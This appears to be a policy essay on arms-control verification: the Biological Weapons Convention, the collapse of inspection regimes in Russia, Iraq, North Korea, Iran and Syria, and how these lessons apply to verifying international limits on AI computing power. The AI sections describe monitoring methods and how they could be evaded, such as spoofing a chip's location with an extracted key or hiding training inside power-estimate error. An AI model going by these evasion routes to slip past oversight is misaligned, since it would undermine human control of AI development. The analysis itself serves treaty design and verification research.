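The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. Parties had to destroy any stocks they held, and they may not help anyone else make such weapons.

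Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by the researcher Richard Guthrie, explains that the convention prohibits everything it covers unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a few grams of anthrax bacteria, but several tonnes, dried and milled to a size that lodges in the lungs, would be illegal anywhere because no peaceful purpose requires them.

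This wording has lasted well. It covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so the parties have never had to update it as they would a training threshold for AI. But under it, someone with a full inventory of a building might still not know whether its contents were legal. Defensive research makes legality harder to judge, since testing a vaccine or a detector can require the same agent that an attacker would use. In the late 1990s the CIA built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without germs, to learn how well it would spread them. US officials regarded the work as defensive, but some government lawyers thought it might violate the convention.

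### Why the 1972 text has no inspections

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, when treaty negotiations were still at an early stage. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that cheap weapons of mass killing would mostly help poorer states. Because the United States was giving up its biological weapons whatever other countries did, even an unverified treaty looked like a gain.

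Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed international inspection, and in 1971 it agreed with the United States on a text that replaced these investigations with a right to complain to the UN Security Council. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the United States, which had already ended its biological weapons program, but deep for the Soviet Union, which would have to end its own to comply.

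### Reports, consultations and complaints

Since 1987 the parties have asked one another for annual reports on such things as high-security laboratories, defensive research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are due by 15 April, but there is no penalty for not sending one. About 70 of the 165 parties submitted reports in 2011, and about half did in 2021. The head of the convention's support unit noted further growth in participation in 2025, especially among states reporting for the first time, according to CBW Events (2025).

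The convention's Implementation Support Unit has only a handful of staff and no authority to check the reports that states submit. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list other weaknesses, including doubts about the reports' accuracy, little analysis of them and restricted access to many of them. The Soviet Union submitted reports in the late 1980s while it was running a secret biological weapons programme.

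A state that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for a consultation among the parties. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the parties could not establish whether it had. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the parties again reached no conclusion.

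Russia then became the first state to use the right to complain to the Security Council. It proposed a commission to investigate, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments considered Russia's charges baseless, so the Council probably made the right decision. But a true accusation against any of the five permanent members would also fail, because the accused could veto the investigation.

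The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate reports that a state has used biological weapons, but not suspicions that a state is making or storing them.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. In 1973–74 they set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to do much of the work. Historians estimate that the whole programme, including its military laboratories, employed up to about 60,000 people at its height. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

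The first strong public evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation under the convention, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Researchers did not visit the city until the early 1990s, when they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

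American intelligence agencies had suspicions but knew little about the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, starting with civilian ones and then military laboratories. British and American teams saw several former Biopreparat sites. Russia insisted on equal access, and its inspectors toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, one of which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax. The inspectors presented that plant as evidence that the United States could still make weapons.

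The three governments never agreed on rules for the military visits, and by the mid-1990s the process had stopped. Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed, so nobody outside could confirm that all the work had ended. The visits that did take place also left American drug companies more hostile to inspections, just as governments were starting to negotiate inspections for the whole convention.

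### The protocol that failed in 2001

The negotiations on a verification protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. The chair's final draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence centres, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international body would have visited randomly chosen facilities from among these and sent teams to resolve doubts about declarations. A state could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

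The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes could not save it. It gave three reasons:

- **Security.** Visits could expose American defences against biological attack.
- **Trade secrets.** The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and a visitor might learn a company's production methods.
- **Weak detection.** Inspectors would be unlikely to find a weapons programme hidden in a legitimate plant.

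An American experiment around 1999 supported the third point. A Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada, partly to learn whether anyone would notice. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that officials once considered restricting breweries because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

Inspectors' findings are hard to interpret, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose states declare 2,000 sites, five of which hide weapons work, and inspectors become suspicious at 60% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones. They would suspect three guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so roughly 97% of their suspicions would be wrong. Following up on those suspicions would expose the secrets of many innocent companies.

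The draft's supporters replied that a host could cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and that inspectors would combine visits with declarations and intelligence. The protocol also had to be compared with having no checks at all. The American argument was strong in the case of a small hidden team but much weaker for a programme like the Soviet one, which needed dozens of sites and a false explanation for each.

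China, Iran and others also stood in the way of the protocol because they wanted it to weaken Western export controls on biological equipment, and some states may have been glad to let Washington take the blame. But under the consensus rule, one state's refusal was enough to block it. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned for a year.

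### The position in December 2026

Governments did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they gave a working group four years to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. The group was close to agreement by August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, some of it only in informal talks. This agreement is provisional, because states may withdraw their consent to any paragraph if the whole package fails.

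Even the full package would not create inspections. It would set up a body to advise on science, another to help poorer countries use biology peacefully, and a new group to discuss compliance and verification. States still disagree about what that group should consider. The United States wants it to focus on the bans on making and keeping weapons. Other states want it to cover the whole convention, including the promise to share peaceful technology, and some insist that any verification measures be legally binding.

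Countries also still disagree over export controls, with some importers wanting to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and exporters wanting the final say. An AI treaty could run into the same dispute, since China might ask the United States to relax its controls on advanced chips in return for accepting limits.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised delegates by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to worry less about the technical details and make use of the sudden interest from the US government, which had resisted verification for decades.

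The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found that Washington published no plan and submitted no working paper. At a US lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only briefly at the end, and did not connect it with AI. CBW Events describes US delegates questioning the scope and legal force of verification in the February and August 2026 sessions, but reports no American proposal for an AI system.

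A more detailed proposal would still have had to deal with the convention's definition. AI could search trade records or scientific papers for odd patterns, but Vogel points out in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that such systems have a limited ability to infer intent. They also miss the practical know-how that mattered in past weapons programmes, because nobody writes much of it down.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The parties were due to meet the following week to set dates for the 2027 review conference, which would decide whether to adopt the group's recommendations. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini,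 who chaired the 2022 conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". After 2027, the next review conference is not due until 2032.

### Does the treaty explain the restraint?

The convention's supporters can point to its wide membership, since CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) counted only eight states that had neither ratified nor acceded to it. Guthrie also gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many people feared. No government defends having them, so a state that wants them has to hide its program from most of its own officials and scientists, which makes the work slower and more expensive.

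But secret programmes are harder to count than openly held weapons. The US delegation said in its *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2021) that some states still had sophisticated biological weapons programmes. The United States has named Russia and North Korea, both parties to the convention, and both deny having such programmes. The US accusations are based largely on secret intelligence, and the convention has no means of testing them.

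Lewis argues instead that states held back because biological weapons, though easy to make, are hard to use. They are unpredictable and can infect the attacker. Two episodes fit this explanation. Japan's germ attacks in China in 1942 reportedly made many of its own soldiers ill, and Nixon gave up US biological weapons before there was a treaty. A comparison with chemical weapons, which are more useful on a battlefield, also fits. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, accepted its inspectors and went on using chemical weapons, whereas there are only a few disputed allegations that states have used biological weapons since 1975.

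Low usefulness cannot be the whole explanation, however. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons for decades, and American field tests in the 1960s suggested that the weapons could cover very large areas. Most likely, the nuclear powers accepted a ban because the weapons had limited value, and the ban then discouraged states with only a mild interest in them. But it did not stop a government that wanted them badly. Better technology could also weaken the restraint. Lewis thinks that AI will not remove the difficulties of using these weapons, but that could change if AI helped an attacker design a disease that spread more predictably or vaccinate its own side in advance.

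### What carries over to an AI ban

A purpose-based AI treaty might forbid states to develop AI for designing biological weapons or for disabling another country's nuclear forces. Like the convention, it would cover future methods without naming them. But outsiders would have to judge a state's intent. A model that finds weaknesses in computer networks can help both defenders and attackers, and a state that trained a dangerous model could say it was testing safeguards. Like the convention's exemption for protective work, an exemption for safety research would be hard to leave out, and states could easily abuse it.

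A ban on certain AI capabilities would not depend on intent, but violations would often leave as little evidence as violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. A team may need only a small amount of computing power to adapt an existing model for a forbidden task, and it can copy the result in minutes. One hidden copy would be enough to undo a promise to destroy the model, much as a small culture can grow into a large stock of germs. AI companies would probably resist inspections for the same reason drug companies did, and they would have more at stake because they have model weights to protect.

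The Soviet case shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet most of its secrets stayed hidden for about 15 years. A secret AI project might need only a few hundred people. AI researchers in open societies move between companies and talk more freely than Soviet scientists could, so secrets there may leak sooner. But even a one-year delay could be too long if a country can break out of the treaty in a few months.

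The comparison is much less discouraging for the largest training runs. A biological weapons plant can fit inside an ordinary building, whereas training a frontier model from scratch takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Other states may be able to detect both. A limit on computation would therefore be easier to check than a purpose-based ban, but it could not replace one, because it would do little about the misuse of existing models.

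An unverified ban on advanced AI is less promising than the convention was, because AI is far more useful than biological weapons. Nixon could accept a treaty without inspections because the United States would lose little if others cheated. A government that stopped developing advanced AI could lose a great deal, militarily and economically, if a rival secretly continued. People also don't share an old and widespread revulsion against AI, as they do against spreading disease. The convention was therefore close to the best case for a ban without verification, and the Soviet Union, a founding party, still broke it almost at once.

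Negotiators of an AI treaty could at least avoid copying the convention's complaints procedure, which relies on the Security Council to investigate. The United States and China can each veto an investigation there, so neither could use the procedure against the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection that one party demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule for AI would prevent an accused state from vetoing an inspection, though the state could still refuse to let inspectors in.

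## How inspection regimes break down under rivalry

Rival states have undermined several working inspection systems since the 1990s, in different ways. Some hosts blocked particular sites or expelled the inspectors. Two missile treaties between the United States and Russia expired, and their inspections ended. Inspectors kept working in Syria, but a powerful government protected the country after they caught it breaking the rules. Designers of a new system need to know which of these failures to guard against, because a rule that prevents one may not prevent another.

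### American and Russian missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned them indefinitely but provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, but Russia denied the charge, and the United States could not prove it publicly without revealing how it knew. Inspectors might have missed the missile, since they could visit only declared sites under the treaty.

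*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how the START treaty on long-range weapons let each country station inspectors permanently at certain sites of the other, where they could check every vehicle large enough to hide a missile. START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, did not take effect until February 2011, so for 14 months neither side inspected the other. Inspections resumed because both governments wanted the new treaty.

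New START dropped the permanent inspectors but made counting more exact. START had assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that in the last START data exchange, the United States appeared to have more than 5,900 deployed warheads, although the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Under New START, each side declared how many warheads each missile carried, and visiting inspectors chose one missile to check.

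Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight elsewhere. A State Department table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows that the United States had used 14 and Russia 12 by October of the second year. By March 2020 the two countries had completed 328 inspections. Nine full years at the combined maximum of 36 a year would give 324, so they used nearly the whole quota.

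The end came in stages:

- *March 2020.* Both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- *8 August 2022.* Russia refused to resume them, blaming Western travel restrictions for keeping its inspectors out of the United States. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, a State Department spokesman answers that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections.
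- *31 January 2023.* The United States formally found Russia in non-compliance, for the first time under New START.
- *February 2023.* President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending most notifications about its missiles, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas.
- *5 February 2026.* The treaty expired.

Both countries said after the suspension that they would keep to the limits. American officials could still roughly judge Russia's compliance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they thought Russia had probably been under the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022. The State Department later thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it during parts of 2024. An excess that small would matter little militarily, but the growing doubt shows how quickly knowledge from inspections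 becomes outdated.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the disarmament alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In September 1991 it trapped a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found documents about its nuclear programme. UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

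Iraq stopped new inspections in August 1998 and ended the remaining monitoring on 31 October. It agreed to cooperate again in November under the threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM soon reported that it was still not cooperating fully. On 16 December UNSCOM withdrew its staff, hours before the United States and Britain began bombing. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back for almost four years, although it is often wrongly said to have expelled them in 1998.

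Without inspectors in the country, foreign governments overestimated Iraq's weapons capabilities. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A new UN inspectorate started work in Iraq that November, carried out 731 inspections in under four months and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway, and their own search teams later found no stockpiles. The absence of inspectors can therefore make a rival look more dangerous than it is, and accurate inspections don't help if the most powerful government ignores their findings.

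### North Korea

IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992 and soon found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The government refused them access to two suspected waste sites. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

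In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a route to a bomb that doesn't need plutonium, and in November oil shipments to North Korea stopped. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its frozen nuclear plants. It broke the inspectors' seals, and the last inspectors left on 31 December. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and tested a second weapon the next month.

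Outsiders could still tell from satellite images whether the Yongbyon reactor was running, but uranium enrichment was much harder to follow. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Outside analysts had not publicly identified the building as an enrichment plant.

### Iran

Iran has had a basic inspection agreement with the IAEA since 1974. A 2015 deal with six major powers gave inspectors much wider access from January 2016, including continuous monitoring of centrifuge workshops. The extra checks cost only an estimated €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to it for another year, then reduced its cooperation in steps until it stopped carrying out the deal altogether in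 February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made after that.

Basic inspections continued, and inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

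Attempts to restore inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites have mostly failed. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Inspectors could still visit undamaged sites until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. An interim US–Iranian deal in June provided for inspections, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

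By late November 2026 Iran had still not opened the bombed sites to IAEA inspectors. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in June and September, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency carried out no other inspections in the latest quarter. The IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the UN Security Council. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and each has a veto.

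The IAEA is most concerned about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it estimates was 440.9 kg on the day the bombing began. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The IAEA assumes that a bomb needs roughly 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes satellite images of regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had kept some of this uranium, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carried. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant is.

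The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has refused to proceed with talks about monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work. Iran's fear is reasonable, since an attacker could use an honest declaration of where the uranium is to decide where to bomb, though Iran may be using these complaints to hide something. The case closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states refuse inspections when openness endangers them.

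### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by June 2014, but chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible, and the team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

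Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017 and twice more in November, and the team had to stop work. The convention's members partly got around the veto in June 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a light penalty for using nerve gas. Inspectors could search freely for hidden weapons only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might need checking.

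### The cases compared

Warning time in the table runs from the first clear sign that access was ending to its loss.

| System | Years of access | How it ended | Warning time | What outsiders could observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1988–2001 | Inspections reached their agreed end date | 13 years | Missile tests, through national intelligence, but with little evidence to publish |
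| New START | 2011–2020 | Pandemic pause; Russia refused to resume in 2022; treaty expired in 2026 | Almost none before the pause | Launchers and bases; warhead numbers only roughly |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | 1991–1998 | Iraq blocked inspections; the UN withdrew its staff before air strikes | About four months | Buildings, but not their contents |
| IAEA in North Korea | 1992–2002 and 2007–2009 | North Korea expelled the inspectors both times | 19 days in 2002; about two days in 2009 | Reactor activity and nuclear tests; very little enrichment |
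| IAEA in Iran | Wider access 2016–2021; basic access to most sites until 2025–26 | Iran withdrew the wider access; after the 2025 strikes it closed the bombed sites | 21 months for the wider access; none before the strikes | Damage and traffic, but not the uranium |
| OPCW in Syria | From 2013 | Inspectors stayed, but Russia ended the mandate of the team that assigned blame | 24 days from the first veto | Samples and witnesses from attacks; no hidden stocks |

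In three of the six cases (Iraq in December 1998, Russia in 2020 and Iran in June 2025), inspectors left for safety or health reasons and then could not return, so the government did not have to order them out. Refusing to restart inspections is easier for a government than expelling inspectors, because it can present the refusal as a temporary precaution and there is no particular day on which the other parties have to respond. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing a date on which inspections resume unless all parties agree to extend the pause.

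Interruptions to inspections also do lasting harm. If inspectors return to Iran, they will start without knowing how much nuclear material or how many centrifuges it has (Defense One, 2026). They would have to rebuild this inventory from Iran's own declarations, and any gap could reflect cheating, bomb damage or poor records.

### Why some inspections last longer

Reciprocal benefit explains New START's record fairly well. A government that closed its bases to the other side's inspectors would lose its own access in return. A US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine after the first year that the two countries often inspected each other within days. In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, inspections ran in one direction, and the host received something else in return, such as fuel oil or sanctions relief. When other governments took that reward away, the host had less reason to admit inspectors.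 Inspectors were gone from North Korea about seven weeks after the decision to stop the oil.

Russia ended inspections in 2022 even though this meant losing its own access to American bases. It may have valued that access less than the chance to put pressure on Washington during the war in Ukraine. It may also have needed inspections less than the United States did, because the United States publishes far more about its own forces.

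Inspectors' neutrality seems to matter less for access than one might expect. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other, and their system lasted longer than UNSCOM, the UN's weapons inspection commission in Iraq. UNSCOM relied on staff and intelligence lent by governments, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used it to spy on Iraqi military communications. The UN replaced it with a body that employed its own inspectors, but Iraq admitted them only when it faced invasion. The IAEA is even more independent, but Iran has closed most sites to its inspectors.

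A neutral inspectorate can also face demands to take sides. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November 2026 that the IAEA could not ask to inspect the bombed sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. The agency's head has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but Iran's foreign ministry complains that the agency has not explicitly identified "military aggression" as the main cause of the disruption (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). An inspectorate run by the rivals themselves would not face a demand to choose between them. Third countries are more likely to believe a neutral body, but this advantage helps only if they are willing to act on what it finds.

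New START is strong evidence against a simple version of the sceptics' alternative to both explanations, which is that inspections add little because only countries on good terms accept them. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions, the two expelled each other's diplomats in 2018, and the INF missile treaty collapsed in 2019. Inspections continued at close to the maximum rate throughout. NTI's *New START Treaty* records that the two sides went on exchanging notifications of missile movements even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

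Iran's experience also suggests that inspections can survive bad relations, most easily where the host has least to hide. When Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in April 2024, Iran briefly closed its nuclear sites, but inspectors were back within days. According to the IAEA (2026), inspectors also visited Bushehr in June 2026 while the military conflict continued. But Bushehr is an ordinary power station running on Russian fuel, so Iran gave away very little by opening it.

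The sceptics are right about extreme cases. None of these systems kept full access through a war in which one party was attacking the host or arming its enemy on a large scale. Good relations also helped produce New START, which Washington and Moscow negotiated during a thaw. Iraq accepted inspectors without good relations, after losing a war, but a host that has given in to force has strong reasons to obstruct. Relations seem to matter most when states set up inspections and during the worst crises. At other times, what each side gains from continuing inspections matters more.

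### Four criteria for a new inspectorate

These cases suggest four ways to judge any new inspectorate, including one for AI.

1. Warning time. How much is enough depends on the host's breakout time. North Korea gave 19 days' warning in 2002, but needed almost four more years to test a weapon. Iran's uranium is already close to weapons grade, so a much shorter gap is dangerous. The IAEA considered its verification of that uranium overdue after two and a half months.

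2. Evidence that remains after access ends. Nine years of inspections and data exchanges gave the United States a detailed picture of Russia's forces, which it could partly update from satellites because silos and submarines are large and hard to hide. The IAEA had a precise figure for Iran's enriched uranium, but a truck can move the containers. An inspectorate is in a stronger position if it monitors things that are hard to move and keeps its records outside the host country.

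3. The cost of expelling inspectors. The host should lose something valuable at once, without a vote that its allies can block. The 2015 Iran deal had such a penalty, since any major participant could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Iran still did not open the bombed sites. Once the sanctions were back, Iran had less to lose by continuing to refuse. A series of smaller penalties, each reversible when access returns, might keep more pressure on a host.

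4. Separation from other disputes. North Korea tied inspections to oil, Russia tied them to Ukraine, and Iran ties them to military threats. No treaty can fully insulate inspectors from a war, but it can remove the easier excuses. New START's successor could exempt inspectors' visas and flights from all sanctions, for example. That would have answered Russia's stated objection in August 2022, though probably not its real one.

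## Verifying limits on AI computing power

A cap on computation is probably the easiest limit on AI to verify, but inspectors would still need to find out who holds the chips, where they are and what they are computing. Existing methods can establish the first two fairly well for large sites. Determining what the chips are computing is much harder, because a rack of them looks the same whether it is running a chatbot or training a forbidden model.

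Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that the work took place as reported and that the models involved meet the rules. For undeclared computing, they have to confirm that known data centres are not doing unreported work and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

### A draft treaty with numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Its researchers have written a full treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt AI progress,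 possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

| Subject | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No connected group with more computing power than 16 H100s |
| Register of all larger groups of chips | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days |
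| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval from the treaty's technical body |

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in writing and on site.

These limits are so strict that no one could legally train the equal of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they wanted a margin for improvements in training methods. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft is still useful because its numbers give a definite rule for testing verification methods.

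### How each method works

| Method | What other states learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds which chips, and where | Could start now | Covers only what owners report |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Location and rough size of large data centres | In use | Misses small sites; reveals little about the work |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips are there, and whether any leave | Could start now | Needs the host's consent |
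| Functions built into chips | Location, and possibly a log of the work | Secure versions need years | Owners may tamper; buyers may distrust the maker |
| Monitoring or limiting network traffic | Whether chips are training a model together | Limits need small changes; monitoring is at the pilot stage | New training methods may need less traffic |
| Re-running samples of reported work | Whether the reports are true | Pilot stage | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
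| Interviews and whistleblowing | Hidden sites and false records | Could start now | Depends on how loyal the staff are, and how many know |

A register of AI chips works best if it starts at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites may soon be able to share one training run. But states would also have to trace the chips already in use, and a register that missed just 1% of two million chips would omit 20,000. Owners also write the register themselves, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

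Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites missing from a register. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory or a military base.

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. However, the methods available soonest are therefore also among the most intrusive, and rivals usually refuse intrusive inspections.

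Chips can also help prove their location by replying to servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer instead, making a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be. More advanced functions would record what the chip computes in a log that the owner cannot alter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to make such functions secure against a capable state trying to avoid detection. Getting them into enough chips would take longer.

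Network traffic can help show whether chips are training a large model or running a finished one, because training requires them to exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve a chatbot but could not usefully join a large training run, and inspectors could check the arrangement without seeing any code. This arrangement suits a high cap better than MIRI's low one, since 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about seven and a half months. Closer monitoring would use network taps, which copy the traffic between chips so that a checker can compare it with the reported work.

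Inspectors can test the operator's log of jobs by picking some at random and re-running them on a separate computer to see whether the results match. If 1% of the entries are false, a check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The separate computer would handle secret code and data, so Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified. The data centre could use cryptographic techniques that, as Lawfare explains, let one party run an agreed program on its private data while the other can be certain that the result is genuine without seeing the data.

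Work that the operator left out of the log is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, then comparing that estimate with the log. But any error in the estimate leaves room to cheat. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error equals the output of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in a month.

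Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal sites that no instrument covers. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and offer asylum to people who report violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them. The Soviet germ-weapons programme, which had a much larger workforce, shows the limits of this method.

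### Whether the methods cover for one another

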